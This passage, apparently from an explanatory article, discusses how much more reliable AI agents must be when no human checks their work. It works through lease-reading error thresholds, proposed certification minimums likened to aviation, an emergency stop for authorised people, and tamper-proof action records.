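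The formula gives some idea of how much stricter the requirements should be when nobody checks the model's work. If the owner spends five minutes checking the model's reading of a lease and catches 90% of the errors, using the model is worthwhile at any error rate below about 4.2%. If an agent acts on the lease with no check, the error rate has to be below 0.5%, or about eight times lower. The gap may be wider in practice, because an agent that acts on its own mistake can make more mistakes before anyone looks.

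Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a closed trial to real work. They take the idea from industries such as aviation, which certifies systems before they enter service. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that answers questions about parcels doesn't need to be that reliable, but a company can still decide in advance how many wrong refunds it will accept.

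The reliability required of a language model shouldn't depend only on how autonomous it is. An agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised, and can undo its changes, needs to be less reliable than an assistant that suggests drug doses to a doctor at the end of a night shift. The doctor approves each dose, but this adds little protection if the doctor approves everything.

Companies can also reduce the harm that an error does. Nadella's emergency brake, which would let an authorised person stop a model mid-task, would lower *H* without changing *q*. Constantin reports that Nadella also wants tamper-proof records of what models do, and the brake would need something like them. Somebody may notice an agent deleting files in time to stop it, but if an agent enters wrong figures, nobody has a reason to use the brake until someone reads the records.
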